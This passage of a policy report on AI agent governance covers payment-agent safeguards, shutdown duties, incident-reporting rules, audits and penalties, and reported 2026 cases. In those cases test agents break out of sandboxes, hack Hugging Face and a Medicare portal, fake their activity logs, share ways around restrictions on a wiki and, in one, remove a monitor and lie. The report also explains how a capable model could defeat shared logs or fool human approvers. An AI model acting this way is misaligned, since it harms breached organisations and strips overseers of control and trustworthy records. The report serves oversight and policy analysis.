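Two days before the notice, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, promised in a self-discipline pact to set up monitoring and circuit-breakers that halt an agent when it behaves abnormally (Lianhe Zaobao, *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险*, 2026). A binding law may come later, since the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation (China Policy, *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*).

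### A payment agent from registration to retirement

Suppose a trading company in Shenzhen builds an agent to pay its suppliers. If the company follows all the Chinese guidance, the agent operates as follows.

1. **Registration.** The company gives the agent its own identity code and records who is responsible for it. A first batch of just over 2,000 codes went to agents in key industries in July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準應用推進，首批智能體身份碼完成發放*. The agent gets its own login to the payment system, so the log shows which payments it made.
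2. **Permissions.** The agent may read invoices and pay suppliers on an approved list. It can't add a supplier or change a bank account number. Mondaq's analysis gives the example of a customer-service agent that only needed to look up orders but could also issue refunds, and did.
3. **Human approval.** The company decides that any payment above 10,000 yuan is high-risk and needs a manager's approval. A manipulated agent could still send 200,000 yuan as 25 payments of 8,000, so the company also needs a daily limit on the total.
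4. **Operation.** A monitoring program compares each payment with the purchase order. Mondaq describes how a calendar invitation with hidden instructions could make an approval agent readier to pass payments. If something like this happens, the program blocks the payment and suspends the agent's login. Because a completed transfer may be hard to recover, the company holds each payment for a few hours before sending it.
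5. **Changes.** The company connects the agent to a newer model. It should repeat its tests and review the permissions, because the new model may find uses for its access that the old one never tried. The ministry's rules on upgrades don't apply here, since the agent runs on the company's servers and did not come built into a phone.
6. **Retirement.** The company cancels the agent's login and keys, deletes copies of them from its memory, and looks for processes it left behind. A forgotten scheduled task could otherwise keep paying a supplier every month.

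The manager in the third step can also be fooled. In another of Mondaq's examples, a finance assistant recommends an urgent payment based on a forged invoice, and the manager approves it because the explanation sounds convincing. Approval protects the company only if the manager checks the invoice against a record that the agent can't edit.

Having a person approve every action may also take too long. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to check, checking them all would take more than 33 hours. The company has to choose a small share of actions for approval, so the safeguard can fail if the company misjudges which actions are high-risk.

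No binding rule specific to agents yet requires a company in this position to take any of these steps, but courts and regulators could still penalise carelessness under general law. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the company may have to argue in court that the agent had no authority to bind it. According to Mondaq's analysis, a company without reliable records could lose such a dispute because it can't prove who authorised what.

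### Whether any law requires an off switch

California's SB 1047 came close to becoming law in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models, before they began training, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, including modified versions. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off a customer's training or use of a model.

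Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He did not specifically object to the shutdown duty. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement.

None of the frontier AI laws in force today replaces it. The AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can stop it safely, but this duty concerns uses such as hiring and credit and does not apply yet. It also covers only the product, so halting a hiring tool would leave the underlying model running for all its other customers.

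The EU Code requires signatories to withdraw or recall a model if that is necessary to make its risk acceptable, but it sets no time limit and doesn't require shutdown drills. South Korea's statute requires human supervision of high-impact AI but doesn't mention a shutdown mechanism. China's May guidelines come close to requiring one, but they don't bind companies. According to OhmyNews, the US Congress is discussing kill switches, among other ideas.

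A developer can already turn off a model on its own servers, so the value of a shutdown duty would lie in the preparation it requires. The company would have to know where every copy runs, including those at cloud providers, decide who can order a shutdown at any hour, and find out which customers can't safely lose the service without warning. The register of weights in the EU Code would help it locate the copies. A shutdown duty could not cover open weights that other people have already downloaded, and SB 1047 did not attempt to cover them.

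### Whether the limits would hold a more capable system

All these safeguards assume that people can build limits the agent won't get around. Critics doubt this will remain true of a system that understands software, and perhaps its overseers, better than people do. It could find flaws in a sandbox that its builders missed, or persuade a manager to approve a step whose purpose the manager doesn't understand. It could resist being switched off even without an instinct for survival, because a stopped agent can't finish its task. TC260 writes that models which disable shutdown scripts or hide their actions pose new challenges to people's ability to interrupt AI.

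Adding more safeguards helps less than it seems. Suppose that three safeguards each stop nine out of ten escape attempts. If they fail independently, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

However, a capable model would choose its attempts deliberately. If all three safeguards relied on the same activity log, the model could defeat them all by altering the log. The combined failure rate could then be close to that of a single safeguard, or worse.

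Defenders of these limits can answer that a safeguard doesn't have to be as clever as the system it restrains. A payment system that requires a second key will refuse a transfer without one, however intelligent the agent requesting it. The agent would have to find a flaw in the system or deceive the person holding the key, and each failed attempt could alert its overseers. Limits also give developers time to study a model while it is still weak enough to contain.

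This is a good answer for the agents now working in companies and for somewhat better ones. It is much weaker for superintelligence, which might make no failed attempts that anyone could notice. It also works only if the developer recognises when its limits are no longer enough. The developer can test this by having a skilled team, helped by the model itself, try to defeat the controls, and can reduce the model's access if the team succeeds. The EU Code comes closest to requiring this, because signatories must test the safeguards they rely on and may not proceed while the risk is unacceptable. The steps that OhmyNews reports from Appendix 2 cover a single agent's identity, permissions, approvals and retirement, and none of them makes a halt depend on the model's capability.

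## Reporting incidents to the authorities

A government with no access to a developer's systems usually learns that an agent has got past its safeguards only if somebody reports it. The EU Code and California's SB 53 require developers to report certain incidents, and New York's law will from January 2027. They define a reportable incident so differently that a developer may have to report an event to the EU within five days but not to California at all.

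### Definitions and deadlines

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days | The same |
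| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is imminent | State AI office; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority |
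| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No specific reportable event; developers must monitor and respond to safety incidents | None for single incidents | Science ministry, which receives the results of risk management |
| China, general cybersecurity rules | Serious cybersecurity incidents, whatever the cause | 4 hours for most network operators | Provincial cyberspace authority |

The Chinese and South Korean rules have no category for loss of control. An AI agent's attack on a Chinese network could still be reportable because of the damage to the network, since the reporting rules for such damage apply whether or not AI was involved.

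The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets deadlines in days for companies that have signed the Code. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This list does not include cyberattacks, but the Code sets a separate deadline for reporting them.

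This mismatch could lead to disputes, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording. A provider could claim that a hack counts only if it also causes one of the listed harms. The Commission could reply that the drafters would not have set a deadline for cyberattacks unless they meant to include them. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle the question, because it covers only high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models.

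In California, a critical safety incident is any of these four events:

1. somebody accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

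The last of these, deception, does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois use the same definition.

If a model copies its weights to an outside server and nobody gets hurt, a signatory of the Code has five days to report it. A Californian developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer in the process and the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

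The reporting deadlines also start at different times. Under the Code, the deadline starts when the company becomes aware, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In a memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, New York's governor described the state's 72 hours as running from the developer's own "determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that suspects an incident but reports it only after reaching a firm conclusion three weeks later would be late in the EU but could still be on time in New York.

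### What a report contains

A first report under the Code covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence linking it to the incident, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can leave gaps if it notes them. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguard that failed. The Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

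New York requires much less. According to Morrison Foerster, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. California requires the same information. A company could meet these requirements in one paragraph, and in New York it can amend the report if it learns more. If somebody outside the company has modified the model, the New York report may also explain the limits of what the developer knows, which will matter for open-weight models.

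None of these rules requires the developer to tell the victim.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach began in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a research model that it did not intend to release. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

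| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving each other notes on a shared internal server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of the server, and take it offline |
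| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were mostly looking for ways to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents kept trying when they should have stopped, and some took on goals that other agents passed to them. Others recognised that the attack was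 unauthorised and refused to take part.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. About 1,200 agents found the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. The investigators covered only 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. Their report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of when OpenAI's managers should have known.

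OpenAI concedes that early signs should have triggered a faster response. It estimates that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company had not applied such monitoring to these tests. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI made it after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

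Under California's rules, only the deception category could apply, because no one was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Arnold and Llerena examined that category in July and found it uncertain whether each element was met. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's finding about faked logs, published in August, makes deception much easier to argue.

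The breach is not exempt just because it happened in an internal test, since SB 53 exempts only tests designed to elicit deception and this one measured hacking. The hardest element to establish is that the breach materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought a breach with limited financial damage was far from an event that kills dozens of people. But hundreds of agents had jointly attacked a real company without human direction, and OpenAI itself called this a "warning shot" for the world.

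At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is the clearest position any regulator has taken on these definitions, but it is not a court ruling. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR published its findings. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation.

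**New York.** The RAISE Act was not yet in force, so OpenAI had no duty under it.

**The European Union.** OpenAI has signed the whole Code, which covers cyberattacks even if nobody is hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. It would be hard to argue that this breach was not serious. OpenAI could still have argued that the Act's narrower definition prevails, or that its duties did not cover an internal model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the model mainly responsible for the breach was never released.

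However, GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, and its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. The Code's glossary generally treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, so Sol's reduced safeguards would be a weak reason not to report its part in the attack.

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them on their incidents before making the incidents public, The Financial Express reported. A briefing is not a written report under the Code, and these briefings do not establish whether the Code required written reports.

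The deadline also depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. OpenAI linked its models to Hugging Face on 20 July, but its staff knew earlier that agents had broken into one of OpenAI's own servers. Neither the Code nor SB 53 limits reportable incidents to those that affect outsiders. If the event qualified at all, the deadlines would have been:

| Start of the clock | EU Code, 5 days | California, 15 days | New York, 72 hours, had the law applied |
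|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, staff trace the alert to the test | 2 July | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July, staff find the server compromised | 10 July | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July, OpenAI sees the link to Hugging Face | 25 July | 4 August | 23 July |

The first date is the most doubtful, because the staff who investigated the alert did not understand how serious it was. The second date fits a reasonable reading of the Code, since the agents had taken control of an internal server and OpenAI knew which test they came from. Under that reading, the AI Office would have received a report by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

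### Other breaches in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Meta also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these cases either.

A less obvious incident is harder to classify. In the spring of 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a disused German website for programmers that anyone could edit. They left about 18,000 messages there, sharing test answers and ways around their restrictions, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Outside researchers published the case on 4 September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had covered it.

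OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but the Commission would not say when. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so it is unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied, if any. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "we have seen many losses of control recently", using the term more loosely than the Code does.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

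On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI found out in August, when it reviewed 50 petabytes of old records after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, by writing to a public email address.

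Australia had no law like SB 53 or the EU's that set a deadline for reporting incidents or named the authority to notify. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the way OpenAI had given notice. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, conceded that the company should have been much faster, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

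A European-style rule would have shortened only part of the delay. Even if OpenAI discovered the breach on the last day of August, a five-day deadline would have expired on 5 September. But a deadline that starts with discovery could not have shortened the period between June and August, when the company did not know what its agent had done. Better monitoring would have helped more during that period. California's definition would probably not have covered the breach, since no one was hurt.

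A rule would at least have told OpenAI where to send a report. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, has a confidential channel for these reports, according to its website.

In October Singapore asked AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI promised to alert affected agencies once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but did not commit to a deadline. Lehane said that some governments want to hear at once and others prefer a full analysis. The Code would satisfy both groups, since it provides for a short first report that admits gaps, followed by updates. OpenAI's condition would not satisfy governments that want to hear at once, because a company can take weeks to become confident.

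### Near misses and the burden of reporting

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company does not have to report near misses separately, but its reports on a serious incident must include any pattern of near misses that seems connected with it. The company can add this information after the first report. In California, a developer's quarterly summaries on internal use could include near misses if the developer has assessed them.

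Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty to report an incident only after it has killed people comes too late. Such an incident will become known anyway, they point out, so a government would learn little from the report that it would not have learned from the news. They also object that a developer must know whether a model was deceptive and raised catastrophic risk before having to report, although a report is supposed to help answer such questions. They would require developers to report theft of a model and loss of control even without harm, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards.

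Events at OpenAI support the case for requiring developers to report near misses. The agents' messages in May and their control of an internal server by early July had not yet harmed anyone outside the company, but they were the best warnings of what followed. A duty to report them could have made the company consider them more carefully. It would not have guaranteed this, because the staff who saw the early signs did not recognise their importance.

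The main argument against a broad reporting duty is that it would produce too many reports. If a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and overstep their limits in one of every 10,000, the developer would have to file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. A small office could not read them all, and might miss a serious case among reports of agents opening the wrong folder. Writing the reports would also take time from the people who should be containing the problem. Companies might also look less hard for incidents so that they have fewer to report.

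Most of the reporting burden comes from requiring a full report on every event. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports on less urgent incidents, which companies could combine and anonymise. They also suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid a report by skipping the assessment. The Code already lets a signatory cover several similar incidents in one report. Urgent notices could then be kept for cases in which an agent breaks out of its environment or reaches an outside system, since these are rare enough for the authorities to read each notice.

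The voluntary guidance US agencies issued on 16 October could serve as a starting point for a legal definition. It defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or human oversight set by their operator, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The definition doesn't require injury or deception, so the Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. Lawmakers would still need to explain what "significant" means before using the definition in a law.

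### Confidential reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report with anonymised, combined details of the incidents it has reviewed. The AI Office also treats the reports it receives as confidential, and the Code does not require signatories to publish them.

There are good reasons to keep these reports confidential. A report may describe a security flaw that other companies have not yet repaired, and publishing it would help attackers. A developer that expects its report to be published may also let its lawyers remove useful details. Victims also have an interest in confidentiality, and OpenAI says it lets affected organisations decide whether it names them.

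Too much secrecy, however, prevents other people from learning from an incident or checking how the authority handled it. Arnold and Llerena note that researchers, rival companies' staff and even OpenAI employees could raise many of the important questions about the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI had chosen to publish an account. They also criticise state laws that limit what officials can share about internal use, because federal agencies are better placed to judge threats to national security. The AI Act does allow the Commission to share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

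Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether companies comply. In the German case, the public knows that OpenAI filed a report but cannot tell whether it was on time. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee in California's State Assembly, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the state's first yearly report lists no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing reportable happened or companies failed to report what did. For each report, authorities could publish the dates when the incident began, when the company learned of it and when the company reported it. Outsiders could then check whether the company had met the deadline, and the dates would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

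## Audits, inspections and penalties

The European Commission can question a developer, test its model and take the model off the market. The attorneys general of California and New York can sue a developer that breaks their states' laws, but neither law gives officials a right to examine a model. Illinois will require yearly checks by independent auditors from 2028.

### The Commission's powers

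The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, its AI Office held technical dialogues, in which staff and providers discussed how to assess and reduce risks. The European Commission still treats these dialogues as the first step. If they are not enough, it has four formal powers:

1. It can request documents and information. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can lead to a fine.
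2. It can evaluate the model, either with its own staff or through independent experts.
3. It can require changes. Under *Article 93*, as the European Commission publishes it, these range from reducing a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
4. It can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

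The Act's fines of up to 7 percent apply to AI practices it bans outright, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and not to model providers. Some news reports, including The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, mention the 7 percent figure.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights and source code, and for the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with it. The Commission can have more access than the company's own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Like the Code's rule on external evaluators' test runs, this helps to stop a provider from training a model to pass the evaluation.

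In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious harm, for example to health, and a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. This is the closest the EU comes to a veto, because providers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

In an ordinary case, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can ask to see the file. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended.

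The Commission may not have enough people to use these powers often. Before August, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who drafted the Code had wanted 100 people on this work, and expected 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties. With that many providers, the 40 staff would amount to between three and eight per provider, if they did nothing else. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

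### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, whereas Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. It sent another set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

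Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions to the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts on 9 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists the subjects of the panel's special meeting as loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement.

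OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their breaches. The Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. In November the Commission asked for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

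*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that on 18 September Google disclosed a similar breach, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test. Press accounts of the Commission's questions about particular breaches name only OpenAI and Anthropic.

The next step would be formal proceedings, which can end in a fine. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open proceedings against both companies soon, though the decision could slip to January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By December 2026 the Commission had not announced any infringement finding or fine.

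### Whether the AI Act covers a test that goes wrong

Both companies have a serious legal defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the breaches happened during tests, so many lawyers think the Act does not cover the breaches. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that a Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

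The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it meant to run a sealed test, and the Commission could reply that agents on another company's servers were operating in the real world. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already on sale when the test took place. Bloomberg's sources suggest a related argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is much harder to sustain for a model that the company never released.

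If the companies win this dispute, the EU's most detailed rules will have little force during pre-release testing, when developers remove safeguards and give agents difficult tasks.

### Enforcement in the American states

In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish its safety plan, failing to follow the plan, making a false statement about catastrophic risk or failing to report an incident. The attorney general can demand documents under general investigative powers, but cannot order a developer to hand over a model for testing.

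The attorney general's investigation of the Hugging Face breach may show how well this works. The Office of Emergency Services has said that OpenAI did not have to report the breach, so a case based on late reporting would start out weak. A case that OpenAI broke its own published plan would not depend on whether the breach met the definition of an incident.

New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for each later one. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 had set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. Neither state requires an independent audit, but Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to undergo one every year from 2028.

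South Korea's maximum fine is much lower. A company that disobeys a corrective order under the AI Basic Act can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### What an auditor can establish

An auditor with access to records and staff can answer many factual questions about control, such as whether the company ran the tests in its plan, who approved a release and whether agents can edit their own activity logs. Before the Hugging Face breach, an auditor who asked whether OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring covered its hacking tests would have learned that it did not, and the company could have fixed the gap in time.

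No auditor can certify that a model will stay under control. If 3,000 independent test runs produced no violations, an auditor could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below one in 1,000. For a model that performs a million tasks a day, that allows up to 1,000 violations daily. The rate in actual use could be higher if the model can detect tests and behaves differently during them.

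A company audited against its own plan can pass every year if the plan's thresholds are lenient. An audit is also limited to its agreed scope. METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face breach, for instance, left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. A yearly audit may also describe a model that the company replaced months earlier. The external auditors promised in the White House Accord will face the same limits.

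The company usually chooses and pays its auditor, who may be reluctant to criticize it for fear of losing next year's contract. The Commission partly avoids this problem by appointing its own experts. It considers whether they share owners, staff or funding with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in the previous 12 months.

California's AB 1405, from the 2025–26 session, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, where the public could report misconduct. Enrolment would make bad auditors easier to identify, but it wouldn't change who pays them. SB 813, from the same session, would as first drafted have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify models, and given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. That defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification,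 but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may notice a problem months before an auditor arrives. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever made the report an update at least once a month.

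The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who finds that agents have taken over a server is clearly covered, but a network engineer who finds the same thing may not be, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report suspected legal violations, but a developer whose agent is dangerous may not have broken any law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

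In the EU, anyone who works with a provider can report possible violations through a secure online tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel. The AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower directive, which prohibits retaliation, to people who report breaches of the Act, whether or not they work on safety.

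Whistleblowers are especially useful to the EU because much of its system relies on what providers say about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil-society groups and researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including those about training compute and test results. Until the EU can check them, a provider's employee may be the only person able to tell the Commission that a Model Report is wrong.

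### Whether the penalties deter

Suppose an invented company has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion a year. Its maximum penalties would be:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Amount for this company | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | $600 million | 3% |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
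| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won | About $20,000 | 0.0001% |

The company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. California would have to prove 600 violations to reach the European maximum. The total penalty would depend on how a court counted violations, since SB 53 does not specify whether a false statement that stays on a website for 100 days is one violation or 100.

Now suppose that a full risk assessment would delay a release by a month and cost the company $100 million in profit. A fine of $1 million would not make the assessment worthwhile even if the company were certain to pay it. A fine of $600 million would, provided the company put its chance of paying at more than one in six:

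$100 million / $600 million = 0.17

Fines are often below the maximum, and the chance of one depends partly on politics. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers, warning that the credibility of the rules depends on it. If companies believe that the Commission will not fine an American developer, the 3 percent ceiling will not deter them.

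The power to withdraw a model could deter developers more than the fine. If the invented company earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, all of it from one model, withdrawing that model would lose it $333 million in revenue a month. After two months, the lost revenue would exceed the maximum fine.

The American penalties are too small to deter a large company on their own. They may still have some effect on a company that cares about its reputation, because a lawsuit by a state would be public and could alarm customers such as banks and hospitals.

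Penalties are more useful when they punish failures that come before a catastrophe, such as breaking a safety plan or misleading a regulator. A fine imposed afterward would do little good, since the damage could exceed everything the company owned. Both the European and Californian laws allow penalties for these earlier failures, but only the European fines are large enough to affect a decision about a major release.

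### Export controls on models

Governments can also restrict models under trade laws. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The main US statute for controlling exports of commercial technology, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, is based chiefly on national security and foreign policy, with no separate ground for loss of control. The government can use the act without showing that a developer has broken a safety rule, which makes it a fast and powerful tool. But controlling who receives a model abroad does little to make the developer monitor its own agents.

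On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson gave several reasons, including preventing misuse and ensuring "that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministry also warned that malicious groups could use the technology to attack infrastructure, defence industries and government systems.

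ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reads the draft as covering the core technology of a model that meets any of three tests:

- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

According to The Straits Times, the model must also have been trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or public safety if it leaked. The compute threshold matches California's, but no released Chinese model is thought to have reached it. ChinaTalk counts four released Chinese models with at least 2 trillion parameters. A developer can adjust a model's parameter count more easily than its capability, so it could build a model just below the 2 trillion threshold.

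The draft exempts foreign customers' use of a Chinese model through an app or website. This fits the aim of human control, because the developer still runs the model and can switch it off. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, and it would give open-source exports simplified procedures such as automatic licences. These provisions fit the aim poorly, since nobody can recall published weights.

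According to ChinaTalk, the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. The exemptions support that view, because they largely exclude published models and leave the controls to cover what competitors could not otherwise obtain. Human control is therefore a stated reason for the draft but probably not its main purpose.

The ministry allowed a month for comments. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies, including sales of intellectual property and changes that put a Chinese owner under foreign control.

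### The threat to the state laws

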